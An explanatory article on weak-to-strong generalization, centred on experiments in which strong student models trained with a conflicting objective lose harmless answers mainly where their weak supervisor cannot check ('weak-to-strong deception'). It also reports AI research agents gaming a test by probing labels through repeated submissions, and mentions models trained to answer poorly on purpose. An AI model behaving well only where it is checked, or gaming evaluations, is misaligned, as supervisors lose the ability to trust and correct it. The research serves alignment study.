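# Weak-to-strong generalization when the strong student holds conflicting objectives

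## Weak supervision of a strong model and the cooperative student it assumes

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong AI model trains on a weaker model's labels and outperforms that weaker model. Researchers study it as a small version of a problem they expect to face later, when people have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers today usually shape a language model's behavior with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters judge the model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, a rater cannot reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

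Researchers cannot yet test how well humans would supervise a superhuman model, because no such model exists. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) proposed a substitute experiment in which a small language model takes the human's place and a large one takes the superhuman model's. Because the researchers have the correct answers, they can measure how much of the large model's ability the small model's labels bring out.

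In most of these experiments, the strong model is a cooperative student, with no objective opposed to the one its supervisor teaches. Researchers have since deliberately added such an objective to see whether the gains persist and where losses occur. They use variations of the ordinary procedure and the same measure.

### The procedure and its measure

The procedure needs a task with known answers, such as a set of science questions, each with a proposed answer that is either correct or incorrect. In their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half and kept related items, such as two items about the same passage, in the same half. The procedure then has four steps.

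1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on the first half, using the correct labels. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.) This gives them the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the second half. Some of its labels are wrong, and nobody corrects them.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large model on these weak labels. This is the strong student.
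4. They fine-tune another copy of the same large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

All three models then take the same test, which the researchers mark against the correct answers. The usual summary is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between weak supervisor and strong ceiling that the student covers:

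$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor, 1 when it matches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

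PGR doesn't show the absolute size of the gain or where the remaining errors fall. It is a ratio, so a rise from 78% to 79% under a ceiling of 80% also counts as 0.5. It is also an average over the whole test, so a student that scores 70% on 1,000 questions gets the same PGR whether its 300 errors are scattered across the test or concentrated in the cases the weak supervisor cannot judge. The location of the errors matters a great deal when the student might hold a conflicting objective.

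The labels in step 2 can be hard, giving only "correct" or "incorrect", or soft, giving the supervisor's probability that the answer is correct. If the weak supervisor gives one answer a 0.55 chance of being correct and another a 0.95 chance, hard labels mark both "correct" and train the student toward certainty on both. Soft labels train it toward 0.55 on the first and 0.95 on the second. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks and hard labels for chess puzzles, where the label was the move that the weak model rated most likely.

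### What the first experiments found

The models in the 2023 study all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. They were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, comparable to OpenAI's older GPT-2.

On 22 language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects, the students almost always beat their supervisors. The researchers converted every dataset to a two-way choice with balanced classes, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 students with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was only about 25%. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers raised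 that median to nearly 80%. Larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones, which is encouraging if the eventual aim is to supervise very large models.

In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size.

The third task, reward modeling, is the closest of the three to the way companies actually train assistants, and it takes some explaining. Its raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a judgment about which answer is better. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. To turn two scores into a prediction, the reward model takes their difference and squeezes it into a probability:

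$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. The probability that A is better is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.73 when A scores one point higher than B. The value 0.73 is a soft label, and rounding it gives the hard label "A is better". In the weak-to-strong setup, a weak reward model trains on human preferences and produces these probabilities for new pairs, and a strong reward model trains to reproduce them.

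In reward modeling, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. An extra round of training on the conversation text, without the preferences, raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and said they could not yet explain why results differed between the language tasks and reward modeling.

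### Results in 2026

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, the same general kind of task on which the 2023 students had recovered a tenth of the gap. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings through a common forum. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

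The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's announcement of the work, gives the figures for tasks that the agents had not worked on. Their best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made matters worse on code. When the researchers moved one method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one simple way of doing it. (The announcement calls the method they moved the most effective one. The technical account calls it one of the best, and gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data.)

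The test data also guided the search that produced the 0.97, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions and see the PGR each time. One agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Others worked out the correct label for an item by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose or fell. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the setup, but unlimited scoring still favors methods that happen to fit one particular test. The 0.94 and 0.47 are better guides because the researchers allowed changes to the settings, but not to the method, for those results.

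The difference between 0.97 and the 10% from 2023 doesn't measure progress, because the models, data and ceilings all differ. The human-tuned 0.23 is the only baseline measured under the same conditions as the 0.97. A gain on familiar preferences may also disappear on unfamiliar ones, a kind of failure that *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines in weak-to-strong reward models. These results suggest that PGR can come close to its maximum for a pair of small models on some tasks, but it varies a lot from task to task, and the one trial at production scale produced no clear gain.

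### Why a student can beat its supervisor

It is not obvious that this should work, because training pushes the student to match the weak labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, and PGR would be 0.

Burns and colleagues explain weak-to-strong generalization by what the strong model has already learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code has probably also formed some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The weak supervisor's labels only need to pick out that distinction from the many others the student already represents, rather than teach it, and labels that are right most of the time can do that. The wrong labels may fit nothing the student represents, which would make them hard to learn.

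If this is right, the kind of mistake should matter as well as the number. Burns and colleagues tested that using a simple classifier on top of a larger model's fixed internal features as the student. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could copy its errors exactly and hardly improved on it. In another, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's had been. The student then did far better than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

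They also made copying trivial for a full language model by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's own. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. The student kept all its knowledge of the task, but it could now match the labels more easily by copying the verdict, and training taught it to do that.

Other measurements in the same study are consistent with this explanation. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although all of them trained to match the same labels. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell during training, as one would expect if it learned the general task first and the supervisor's particular errors later. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the correct answer easier to read from the model's internal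 activity using linear probes, which are simple classifiers. Probes trained on correct labels reached 72% on the original model and 78% after the researchers had fine-tuned it on weak labels alone. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use simplified cases to identify three ways a student can outperform its supervisor. Two involve regularization, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. The student can compensate for a supervisor that had too little regularization, or it can have a form that suits the task better. The third is closest to the explanation above. In their model, a small two-layer network, the student learns easy, task-specific features from its supervisor and keeps the hard features it learned in pretraining, which are shared with many other tasks. The supervisor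 could never have learned these hard features.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit that holds more generally. Write $E_w$ for the weak supervisor's error, $E_s$ for the student's error and $D$ for the disagreement between the two models, all measured as distances between predicted probabilities. Then, for some positive constant $C$,

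$$E_w - C\sqrt{D} \;\le\; E_s \;\le\; E_w + C\sqrt{D}$$

If the student copies its supervisor perfectly, $D$ is zero and the two errors are equal, so the student has to disagree with its supervisor to do better. But the training objective is to make $D$ small, and Yao and colleagues warn that too much optimization can eliminate the student's advantage.

The inequality limits how far the student's error can be from the supervisor's, but it doesn't determine the direction. When the two disagree, the student can therefore be either better or worse than its supervisor.

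### What the procedure takes for granted

In the 2023 experiments, when the strong student departed from the weak labels, it usually moved toward the correct answer. This was partly because only the labels and what it had learned in pretraining could shape its answers, so a student that departed from the labels would most likely do the ordinary, correct version of the task.

Burns and colleagues state this assumption in an appendix on how their work fits into a larger plan for alignment. Under the heading of no deceptive alignment in base models, they assume that a pretrained model will be "highly intelligent but not highly agentic", with no long-term goals that would lead it to behave well in training merely as a means to something else. They do not claim that this is true, and they call for work to check it, but their procedure contains no step that would reveal a violation. Wen and colleagues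 also used a base model as their student, so their high PGR values depend on the same assumption.

Some newer methods depend more on the student being cooperative than the original method did. For example, the method that Wen and colleagues carried over to Sonnet 4 first records the strong model's own preference for each pair, before any training. It uses these preferences and the weak labels to estimate which weak labels are likely to be wrong, then replaces those labels with the strong model's preferences. This is sensible when the student is cooperative, since the strong model is usually the better judge, but if the student favored some other objective, this step could introduce that bias into its training labels.

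The standard account leaves out the possibility that a conflicting objective determines the student's behavior where the weak labels are unreliable. A weak supervisor might recognize insults but not instructions for making a dangerous chemical, while its strong student represents both as harmful. If the student is trained only on the supervisor's labels, it may well extend "avoid harm" from the insults to the chemical, which is weak-to-strong generalization at its most useful. If the student also has an objective that favors harmful answers, the accurate labels on insults consistently counteract it. The labels on the chemical are close to guesses and counteract it very little, so that objective could determine the student's answers there. The student would then appear to behave well in every case its supervisor can check, and its overall accuracy might still be higher than the supervisor's.

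Researchers have created such conflicts in three ways. The first is to add a second training objective. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained strong models on a weak supervisor's labels for harmlessness while another part of the training pushed them toward harmful or merely helpful answers. The second is to train in a conflicting behavior beforehand. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes an experiment in which a strong model first learned to give deliberately poor answers and weaker models then supervised its retraining. The third is to write a prompt that gives the model an incentive to answer falsely.

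In this line of work, "superficial alignment" means good behavior only where the supervisor can check it. A separate hypothesis with a similar name holds that alignment training mostly changes a model's style.

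## How the main experiment sets a second objective against the supervisor's

Of these ways to create a conflict, a second training objective is the easiest to control, because researchers can train one copy of the student with it and another without it. Yang and colleagues, whose study first appeared in June 2024, did this with harmlessness as the target, meaning that the model should favor the less harmful of two answers to a prompt. In the version presented at ICLR in 2025, they ask whether strong models might deliberately make mistakes that a weak supervisor cannot recognize in order to get a higher reward on another objective. The experiment itself only counts which answers go wrong, so what it shows about deliberate mistakes depends heavily on how it creates the conflict and how it determines what each model knows.

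### The data and the models

Each item in the CAI-Harmless dataset has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In one item, a user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. The rejected answer lists ways to do it, and the preferred answer suggests assistance programs and legal ways to save energy. Yang and colleagues credit the dataset to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model revises its own harmful answers. They split the data at random into three sets of 4,000 pairs: one with correct labels for the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, one with weak labels for the student, and one for testing.

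The supervisors include all four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The students include larger GPT-2 models, two of Meta's OPT models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and later Mistral-7B. Supplementary tests used LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3-70B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The researchers could only afford to train the 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, so they used LoRA for the two smaller LLaMA models too. They ran each experiment once because of the cost, so there is no direct measure of how much results vary between runs.

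### Three objectives for a reward model

The first half of the study uses reward models. Write $M(x)$ for the probability that a model gives to the correct, harmless answer on pair $x$, with $M_w$ for the weak supervisor and $M_s$ for the student. Training reduces a loss, which here is the cross-entropy between the student's probability $p$ and a target $q$:

$$\ell(p, q) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

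For any given target, this loss is smallest when $p = q$.

With no conflict, the target is simply the weak supervisor's soft label:

$$L_{\text{none}} = \underset{x \in \text{weak set}}{\text{mean}} \; \ell\big(M_s(x), M_w(x)\big)$$

This is ordinary weak-to-strong training, and it shows what the student can achieve when nothing competes with the supervisor.

The explicit conflict adds a term that favors the harmful answer:

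$$L_{\text{explicit}} = \underset{x \in \text{weak set}}{\text{mean}} \Big[\ell\big(M_s(x), M_w(x)\big) + \alpha\, \ell\big(M_s(x), 0\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{M_s(x) < 0.5\}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the added term applies only when the student already leans toward the harmful answer. The term's target of 0 means complete confidence in that answer. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, which gives the added term half the weight of the supervisor's term.

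Suppose the student gives the harmless answer a probability of 0.4. The added loss is $0.5 \times -\log(0.6)$, or about 0.26. If the probability falls to 0.1, the added loss falls to about 0.05. The added loss would disappear if the probability rose past 0.5, but training takes small steps that reduce the loss from its current point, so this term pushes the probability down. The supervisor's term may push it up, and which effect is stronger depends on how sure the supervisor was.

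The explicit conflict makes it harder to correct pairs the student currently gets wrong. It has no effect on pairs the student gets right, so it doesn't reward harm on every pair. The student probably gets around half of the pairs wrong at the start, when its new scoring layer has learned nothing about harm.

The added term also depends on information that the weak supervisor often lacks, namely which answer is harmful. The researchers take this from the correct labels, so the student learns from an imperfect supervisor and an opposing signal that contains no errors. A real developer would be unlikely to face a conflict of exactly this form.

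The implicit conflict is closer to ordinary practice. Here the student trains on the weak harmlessness labels and on 4,000 pairs about helpfulness:

$$L_{\text{implicit}} = \underset{x \in \text{weak set}}{\text{mean}} \; \ell\big(M_s(x), M_w(x)\big) + \underset{x \in \text{helpful set}}{\text{mean}} \; \ell\big(M_s(x), 1\big)$$

In the second term, $M_s(x)$ is the probability the student gives to the more helpful answer. The target is always 1 because these pairs have human labels, which the experiment treats as correct. The two terms have equal weight, but the labels for the competing objective are better than the supervisor's.

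### Whether helpfulness really conflicts with harmlessness

The helpfulness pairs come from different conversations than the harmlessness questions, so they don't directly reward the harmful answer to a harmlessness question. They create a conflict only if what the student learns from them carries over. The pairs come from HH-RLHF, the dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its crowdworkers had separate conversations for the two goals. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the more harmful reply. They chose the more helpful reply in the helpfulness conversations, where nobody asked them which reply was safer.

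There is good evidence that this carries over. *Constitutional AI* reports that a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone was more helpful than one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but also more harmful. The size of the difference depends partly on what counts as harmless. The researchers told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless answers over evasive ones, and they suspect that this lowered the scores of the model trained for both goals and raised those of the model trained only for helpfulness.

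Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested the conflict more directly. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, using three sizes each of two small language model families, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Some trained on the helpful pairs, some on the harmless pairs and some on both. On an easy test of which answer follows an instruction better, the helpful-only models chose correctly 87% of the time and the harmless-only models 18%. Guessing would give 50%, so harmlessness training had taught those models to prefer the worse answer.

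Training on both goals made the models less safe. On a test about refusing dangerous requests, the mixed models got right only 43% of the items that at least one kind of single-objective model had got right, compared with 87% for offensive requests. Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data. Nearly half of the neurons they found for one goal were also among those for the other. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, its judgments moved in one direction if the activity came from a helpful-only model and in the opposite direction if it came from a harmless-only model.

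These results support the choice of helpfulness as a competing objective, and some come from the same small GPT-2 models. But helpfulness is not simply the reverse of harmlessness, since the harmless-only models often did much better than the helpful-only ones on tests with answers that look helpful but don't do what the user asked (65% against 23% on one test). Tanwar and Atanasova used human labels throughout, so their results show that the two goals interfere, but not whether the losses concentrate where a weak supervisor lacks knowledge.

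The implicit conflict also doubles the training data, from 4,000 pairs for the student trained on harmlessness alone to 8,000 for the student trained on both objectives. Some of the difference between the two students could come from the extra data, regardless of its content.

### From soft labels to hard labels

A reward model judges answers but doesn't write them. Burns and colleagues stopped at the reward model and did not go on to train an assistant with it. In the second half of their study, Yang and colleagues train the text-writing model itself, using preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. There is no separate reward model. Their main method is SimPO, which scores an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by the average log-probability of its tokens (the words or word fragments it consists of):

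$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log P(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. For a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$, the SimPO loss is

$$\text{PO}(a \succ b) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(a) - s(b)] - \gamma\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes a number into a probability. Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 and $\gamma$ to 1. The loss falls as $a$ becomes more probable relative to $b$, and $\gamma$ asks for a margin between them rather than a bare lead. They repeated the experiment with DPO, an older method that uses the total log-probability of an answer and measures the change from a fixed copy of the starting model.

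Yang and colleagues also switch to hard labels, because people who label data for real assistants usually give a choice without a probability. This change also removes the student's most obvious signal of the supervisor's uncertainty in each case.

Write $w^+$ and $w^-$ for the answers that the weak supervisor preferred and rejected, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the answers that are really preferable and not. The three objectives then become

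$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{none}} &= \underset{\text{weak set}}{\text{mean}} \; \text{PO}(w^+ \succ w^-) \\
L_{\text{explicit}} &= \underset{\text{weak set}}{\text{mean}} \Big[\text{PO}(w^+ \succ w^-) + \alpha\, \text{PO}(y^- \succ y^+)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{s(y^+) < s(y^-)\}\Big] \\
L_{\text{implicit}} &= \underset{\text{weak set}}{\text{mean}} \; \text{PO}(w^+ \succ w^-) + \underset{\text{helpful set}}{\text{mean}} \; \text{PO}(y^+ \succ y^-)
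\end{aligned}$$

The structure is the same as before, except that the supervisor's choice replaces its probability. The explicit term now trains the student to prefer the truly harmful answer whenever the student already assigns that answer the higher probability. In the last line, $y^+$ is the more helpful answer.

In preference training, the student first trains to write the answers its supervisor preferred, then learns to prefer them to the alternatives. If the supervisor preferred a harmful answer by mistake, the student therefore practices writing it before the second stage begins.

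In both halves of the study, the student is a base model that starts without the opposing goal. It acquires any tendency toward the harmful answer from the loss, while learning from its supervisor. The student with no conflict is a separate copy trained from the same starting point, not an earlier stage of the same model. The experiment can therefore show which parts of the supervisor's objective a student fails to learn when another objective competes with it, but not how a model that already had its own goal to protect would respond to supervision.

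### The four areas of knowledge

To find out where the losses occur, Yang and colleagues sort the test pairs by whether each model "knows" them. A model "knows" a pair if it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75. They repeat the analysis with thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85.

They apply this test to the weak supervisor and to the strong ceiling, both of which were trained on correct labels. Testing the student instead of the strong ceiling would make the comparison uneven, because the student was trained on worse labels than its supervisor was. A pair can therefore count as known to the strong model even if the student never answered it confidently.

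The threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a score difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. For a reward model, the harmless answer has to score 1.1 points higher than the harmful one. Under SimPO, which averages logarithms, the harmless answer's tokens have to be about three times as probable as the harmful answer's, by geometric mean. This measures how readily the model would write one answer rather than the other, a looser sense of "knowing" than a probability that the answer is harmless. Under DPO, the totals are so large that the researchers divide them by 50 before computing a probability. They point out that changing the divisor would have the same effect as changing the threshold.

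Combining the two models' results gives four areas. Yang and colleagues state the order in which they expect a conflicting objective to damage these areas.

| Area | Strong ceiling's probability for the correct answer | Weak supervisor's probability for the correct answer | Expected order of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-unknown, weak-unknown | below 0.75 | below 0.75 | first |
| Strong-unknown, weak-known | below 0.75 | 0.75 or more | second |
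| Strong-known, weak-known | 0.75 or more | 0.75 or more | third |
| Strong-known, weak-unknown | 0.75 or more | below 0.75 | last |

The word "unknown" is misleading here, because it covers confident mistakes as well as uncertainty. A pair counts as weak-unknown whether the supervisor gives the harmless answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.05. The supervisor would barely guide the student on the first pair, but would push it strongly toward the harmful answer on the second. By definition, all of the supervisor's mistakes on the test are in the two weak-unknown areas.

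The expected order combines a prediction about learning with a judgment about what would be good for the supervisor. The prediction is that a student should lose the answers it is unsure of before the ones it knows well. The judgment is that losses do less harm in a weak-known area, where the supervisor could notice and correct them, than in the strong-known, weak-unknown area, which contains the main benefit of weak-to-strong generalization and where the supervisor cannot check the student. That is a reason to hope the strong-known, weak-unknown area suffers last, but not to expect it. If anything, one would expect it to suffer before the area both models know, because the supervisor's labels are often wrong in the former and reliable in the latter.

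### The conflict tax and the deception score

The conflict tax is the set of test pairs that the student gets right when it trains on harmlessness alone and wrong when it trains with a conflicting objective. Here "right" only requires a probability of at least 0.5 for the correct answer, not the 0.75 that counts as knowledge. The deception score is the share of this tax that falls in the strong-known, weak-unknown area:

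$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{pairs that turn wrong in the strong-known, weak-unknown area}}{\text{all pairs that turn wrong}}$$

Suppose, for example, that 200 of the 4,000 test answers become wrong under conflict. Of these, 80 are in the area neither model knows, 20 in the area only the weak supervisor knows, 30 in the area both know, and 70 in the area only the strong model knows. The deception score is then 70/200, or 0.35.

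The score doesn't measure the size of the damage. It would still be 0.35 if only 20 answers had turned wrong and 7 of them were in that area. The conflict tax also differs from the fall in accuracy, because it leaves out answers that turn from wrong to right. If 150 other answers in the example had done so, accuracy would fall by only 50 answers in 4,000, or 1.25 percentage points, but the tax would still be 200.

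Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of weak-to-strong deception, because they think the conflict should cause no losses in the strong-known, weak-unknown area. That standard is too strict. Two training runs with the same objective would probably disagree on some borderline answers, and some of those would be in that area by chance. It would be better to compare the score with the area's share of the answers that the no-conflict student got right. If that share were 35%, losses spread evenly over those answers would produce a score of about 0.35. Only a clearly higher score would suggest that the conflict does particular damage in that area, and it still wouldn't show why.

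The question about stealing electricity is a real case that adds one to the fraction's numerator. GPT-2 supervised Mistral-7B, which was trained with SimPO under the implicit conflict. GPT-2 gave the harmless answer a probability of 0.43 and the strong ceiling gave it 0.99, so the pair is strong-known and weak-unknown. The student gave it 0.53 without the conflict and 0.30 with it, so the conflict turned a right answer into a wrong one in the area the score counts. But the student was only barely right without the conflict, and GPT-2 itself leaned toward the harmful answer.

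## What the main experiment found

Yang and colleagues found weak-to-strong deception, meaning a positive deception score, in almost all of their experiments and under both kinds of conflict. The score was generally higher when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. Part of that pattern follows from how the score works, and some scores are based on few answers.

### Reward models

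In the reward-modeling half of the study, most students, including some with a conflicting objective, judged harmlessness more accurately than the weak supervisors that had labeled their training data. By overall accuracy alone, those students would count as successes.

Their deception scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when GPT-2-Base, the smallest GPT-2 model, was the supervisor. Under the same supervisor, more capable students had higher scores, and the same student's score was lower when its supervisor was more capable.

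One would expect some of this even if the conflict affected every pair equally. A more capable strong ceiling is confident about more pairs, and a less capable supervisor is confident about fewer. The strong-known, weak-unknown area therefore grows with the gap in capability between the two models, and more of the losses fall inside it. Yang and colleagues point out that the strong-known area grows as the student gets stronger. They also suggest a second possible explanation, that stronger students are more prone to deceive.

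The scores are also based on fairly few answers. When GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, was the supervisor, all the accuracies were roughly between 96% and 99%. A student with 96% accuracy gets 160 of the 4,000 test pairs wrong, so the conflict tax can't be larger than 160 pairs. If the tax were 100 pairs and the score 0.3, the choice of test pairs alone would create a margin of error of about ±0.09. Differences between training runs would add an unknown amount of error, since each setting was run only once. The general trend is more trustworthy than any single score because it appears across many combinations of supervisor and student.

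Yang and colleagues suspected that the soft labels were partly responsible, since they show the student where its supervisor has low confidence. The second half of the study used hard labels, which lack this information.

### Preference training with SimPO

The losses persisted with hard labels, so soft labels aren't necessary for the effect. Under SimPO, deception scores were again positive and again rose with the difference in capability. Yang and colleagues suggest that students may still roughly infer what their supervisor knows from which of its labels are right and which are wrong.

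For one supervisor, GPT-2-XL, the paper also reports how much of the test falls in the strong-known, weak-unknown area, so readers can check how much of the rise in the score comes from that area growing.

| Student | Share of test pairs in the strong-known, weak-unknown area | Deception score, explicit conflict | Deception score, implicit conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
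| OPT-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

If the losses were spread evenly over the test, each score would be about equal to the area's share of the test. All six scores are higher, though OPT-2.7B's score under the explicit conflict is only slightly so. The no-conflict student probably gets fewer pairs right in this area than elsewhere, since its supervisor was least reliable there. That leaves proportionally fewer right answers to lose in this area, which makes the concentration of losses more striking.

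Yang and colleagues note that the score grows faster than the area, and conclude that this is probably mainly because stronger models are more inclined to deceive weaker ones. The results for the explicit conflict support the first of these claims. From OPT-2.7B to Mistral-7B, the area's share roughly doubles while the score becomes almost six times as large. A test pair in the area was about 1.3 times as likely to turn wrong as an average test pair with OPT-2.7B, and about 3.4 times as likely with Mistral-7B.

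The implicit conflict doesn't support the claim that stronger students concentrate their losses more. The score roughly doubled, from 0.19 to 0.40, but so did the size of the area, from 0.08 to 0.17. For all three students, a pair in the area was a little over twice as likely to turn wrong as an average pair, so the losses were about equally concentrated there, and the score rose because the area was larger. The evidence for the claim therefore comes only from the less realistic conflict, which uses the correct labels to reward harmful answers. With three students and one run each, neither pattern is certain.

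A more basic problem with the preference experiments is that weak supervision often didn't work. When GPT-2-Base or GPT-2-Medium was the supervisor, the students failed to match its accuracy. Better supervisors helped, but the students still didn't consistently outperform them. PGR, the usual measure, was often negative.

A student like this can still have a deception score, because the conflict tax is measured from what the no-conflict student got right. But the score measures further damage to a student that weak supervision had already made worse than its teacher. The question about stealing electricity comes from one of these combinations. Such a score is weak evidence about whether a conflict would undo successful generalization, because there was sometimes little to undo. The reward models are better evidence on this point, even though they are further from how a deployed assistant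 works.

### DPO and the LLaMA models

Yang and colleagues also found positive scores when they replaced SimPO with DPO, so the effect doesn't depend on SimPO's particular way of scoring an answer. The models were less accurate under DPO, where the best reached around 90%, compared with nearly 100% under SimPO.

However, SimPO and DPO are offline methods, so the student learns from a fixed set of answers. Under an online method such as PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, the student writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. The student can then discover kinds of answers that the reward model overrates and produce more of them. This could worsen the losses in areas the supervisor doesn't know, but it could also give the supervisor a chance to correct mistakes that never appear in a fixed dataset. The researchers leave online training to future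 work.

The LLaMA experiments used SimPO, both kinds of conflict and six supervisors, from GPT-2-Base to OPT-6.7B. In a comparison of LLaMA-3-8B with LLaMA-3-70B, the losses occurred again and were again more concentrated with the more capable student. This extends the first version of the study, which tested students only up to about 7 billion parameters and expressed the hope that someone would test larger ones.

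Yang and colleagues also compared LLaMA-3-8B with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a more capable model of the same size, and concluded that capability matters rather than size. The last rows of the table above support this conclusion. Mistral-7B is more capable than OPT-6.7B but nearly the same size, and it scores much higher under both conflicts. These comparisons can't isolate capability completely, since the models also differ in their pretraining data and other details, but they make it unlikely that the number of parameters alone determines the score.

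### Other thresholds, conflict strengths and objectives

The threshold of 0.75 that defines the four areas of knowledge is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues also calculated the scores at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. Individual scores changed slightly but still rose with the capability gap. This range of thresholds is reasonably wide, since a model has to favor the correct answer by odds of about 2.3 to 1 to "know" it at 0.70 and about 5.7 to 1 at 0.85.

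Moving the threshold doesn't separate the weak-unknown areas where the supervisor was unsure from those where it was confidently wrong, so the check can't show where students lose more answers.

They also weakened the explicit conflict by reducing its weight, $\alpha$, from 0.5 to 0.25. The deception score was consistently lower with the weaker conflict, meaning that a smaller share of the losses fell in the strong-known, weak-unknown area. A change in the number of losses alone would have left the score unchanged. This is some of the better evidence that the conflict itself affects where the losses occur, although it covers only two strengths and only the artificial kind of conflict.

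The study uses harmlessness as the target except in one small experiment on honesty, defined narrowly as declining to answer a question that has no answer. The prompts were unanswerable questions from UnknownBench. GPT-4 had written the preferred responses and Llama-2-13B-Chat the rejected ones. Helpfulness was again the competing objective, since it encourages a model to offer some information whatever the question. The students were all GPT-2 models trained with SimPO under the implicit conflict, and their deception scores were again positive.

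This experiment is weak evidence that the effect extends beyond harmlessness. Each of the three sets had only 400 pairs, while the competing objective had 2,000, five times as many as the supervisor labeled. Accuracies ranged from about 80% to 100%, so no student got more than about 80 test answers wrong, and the scores are fractions of even smaller counts. A student could also have learned to recognize GPT-4's writing style instead of learning when to decline. Yang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

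The researchers also leave to future work the case where the weak supervisor labels both objectives. A developer who relies on weak supervision for one objective might well rely on it for the other, and the competing labels would then have their own errors.

### Students with no conflicting objective

Yang and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in students trained on harmlessness alone. The ordinary deception score can't measure this, because it compares a student with conflict to one without. They therefore used the strong ceiling as the reference and calculated what they call the absolute deception score:

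$$\text{absolute score} = \frac{\text{pairs in the strong-known, weak-unknown area that the ceiling gets right and the student wrong}}{\text{all pairs that the ceiling gets right and the student wrong}}$$

Most of the absolute scores were well above zero, and they rose with the capability gap, much as the ordinary scores did. The researchers describe this as spontaneous deception, meaning deception that no conflicting objective caused. But they also warn of a simpler explanation, that the student has learned some of its supervisor's wrong labels.

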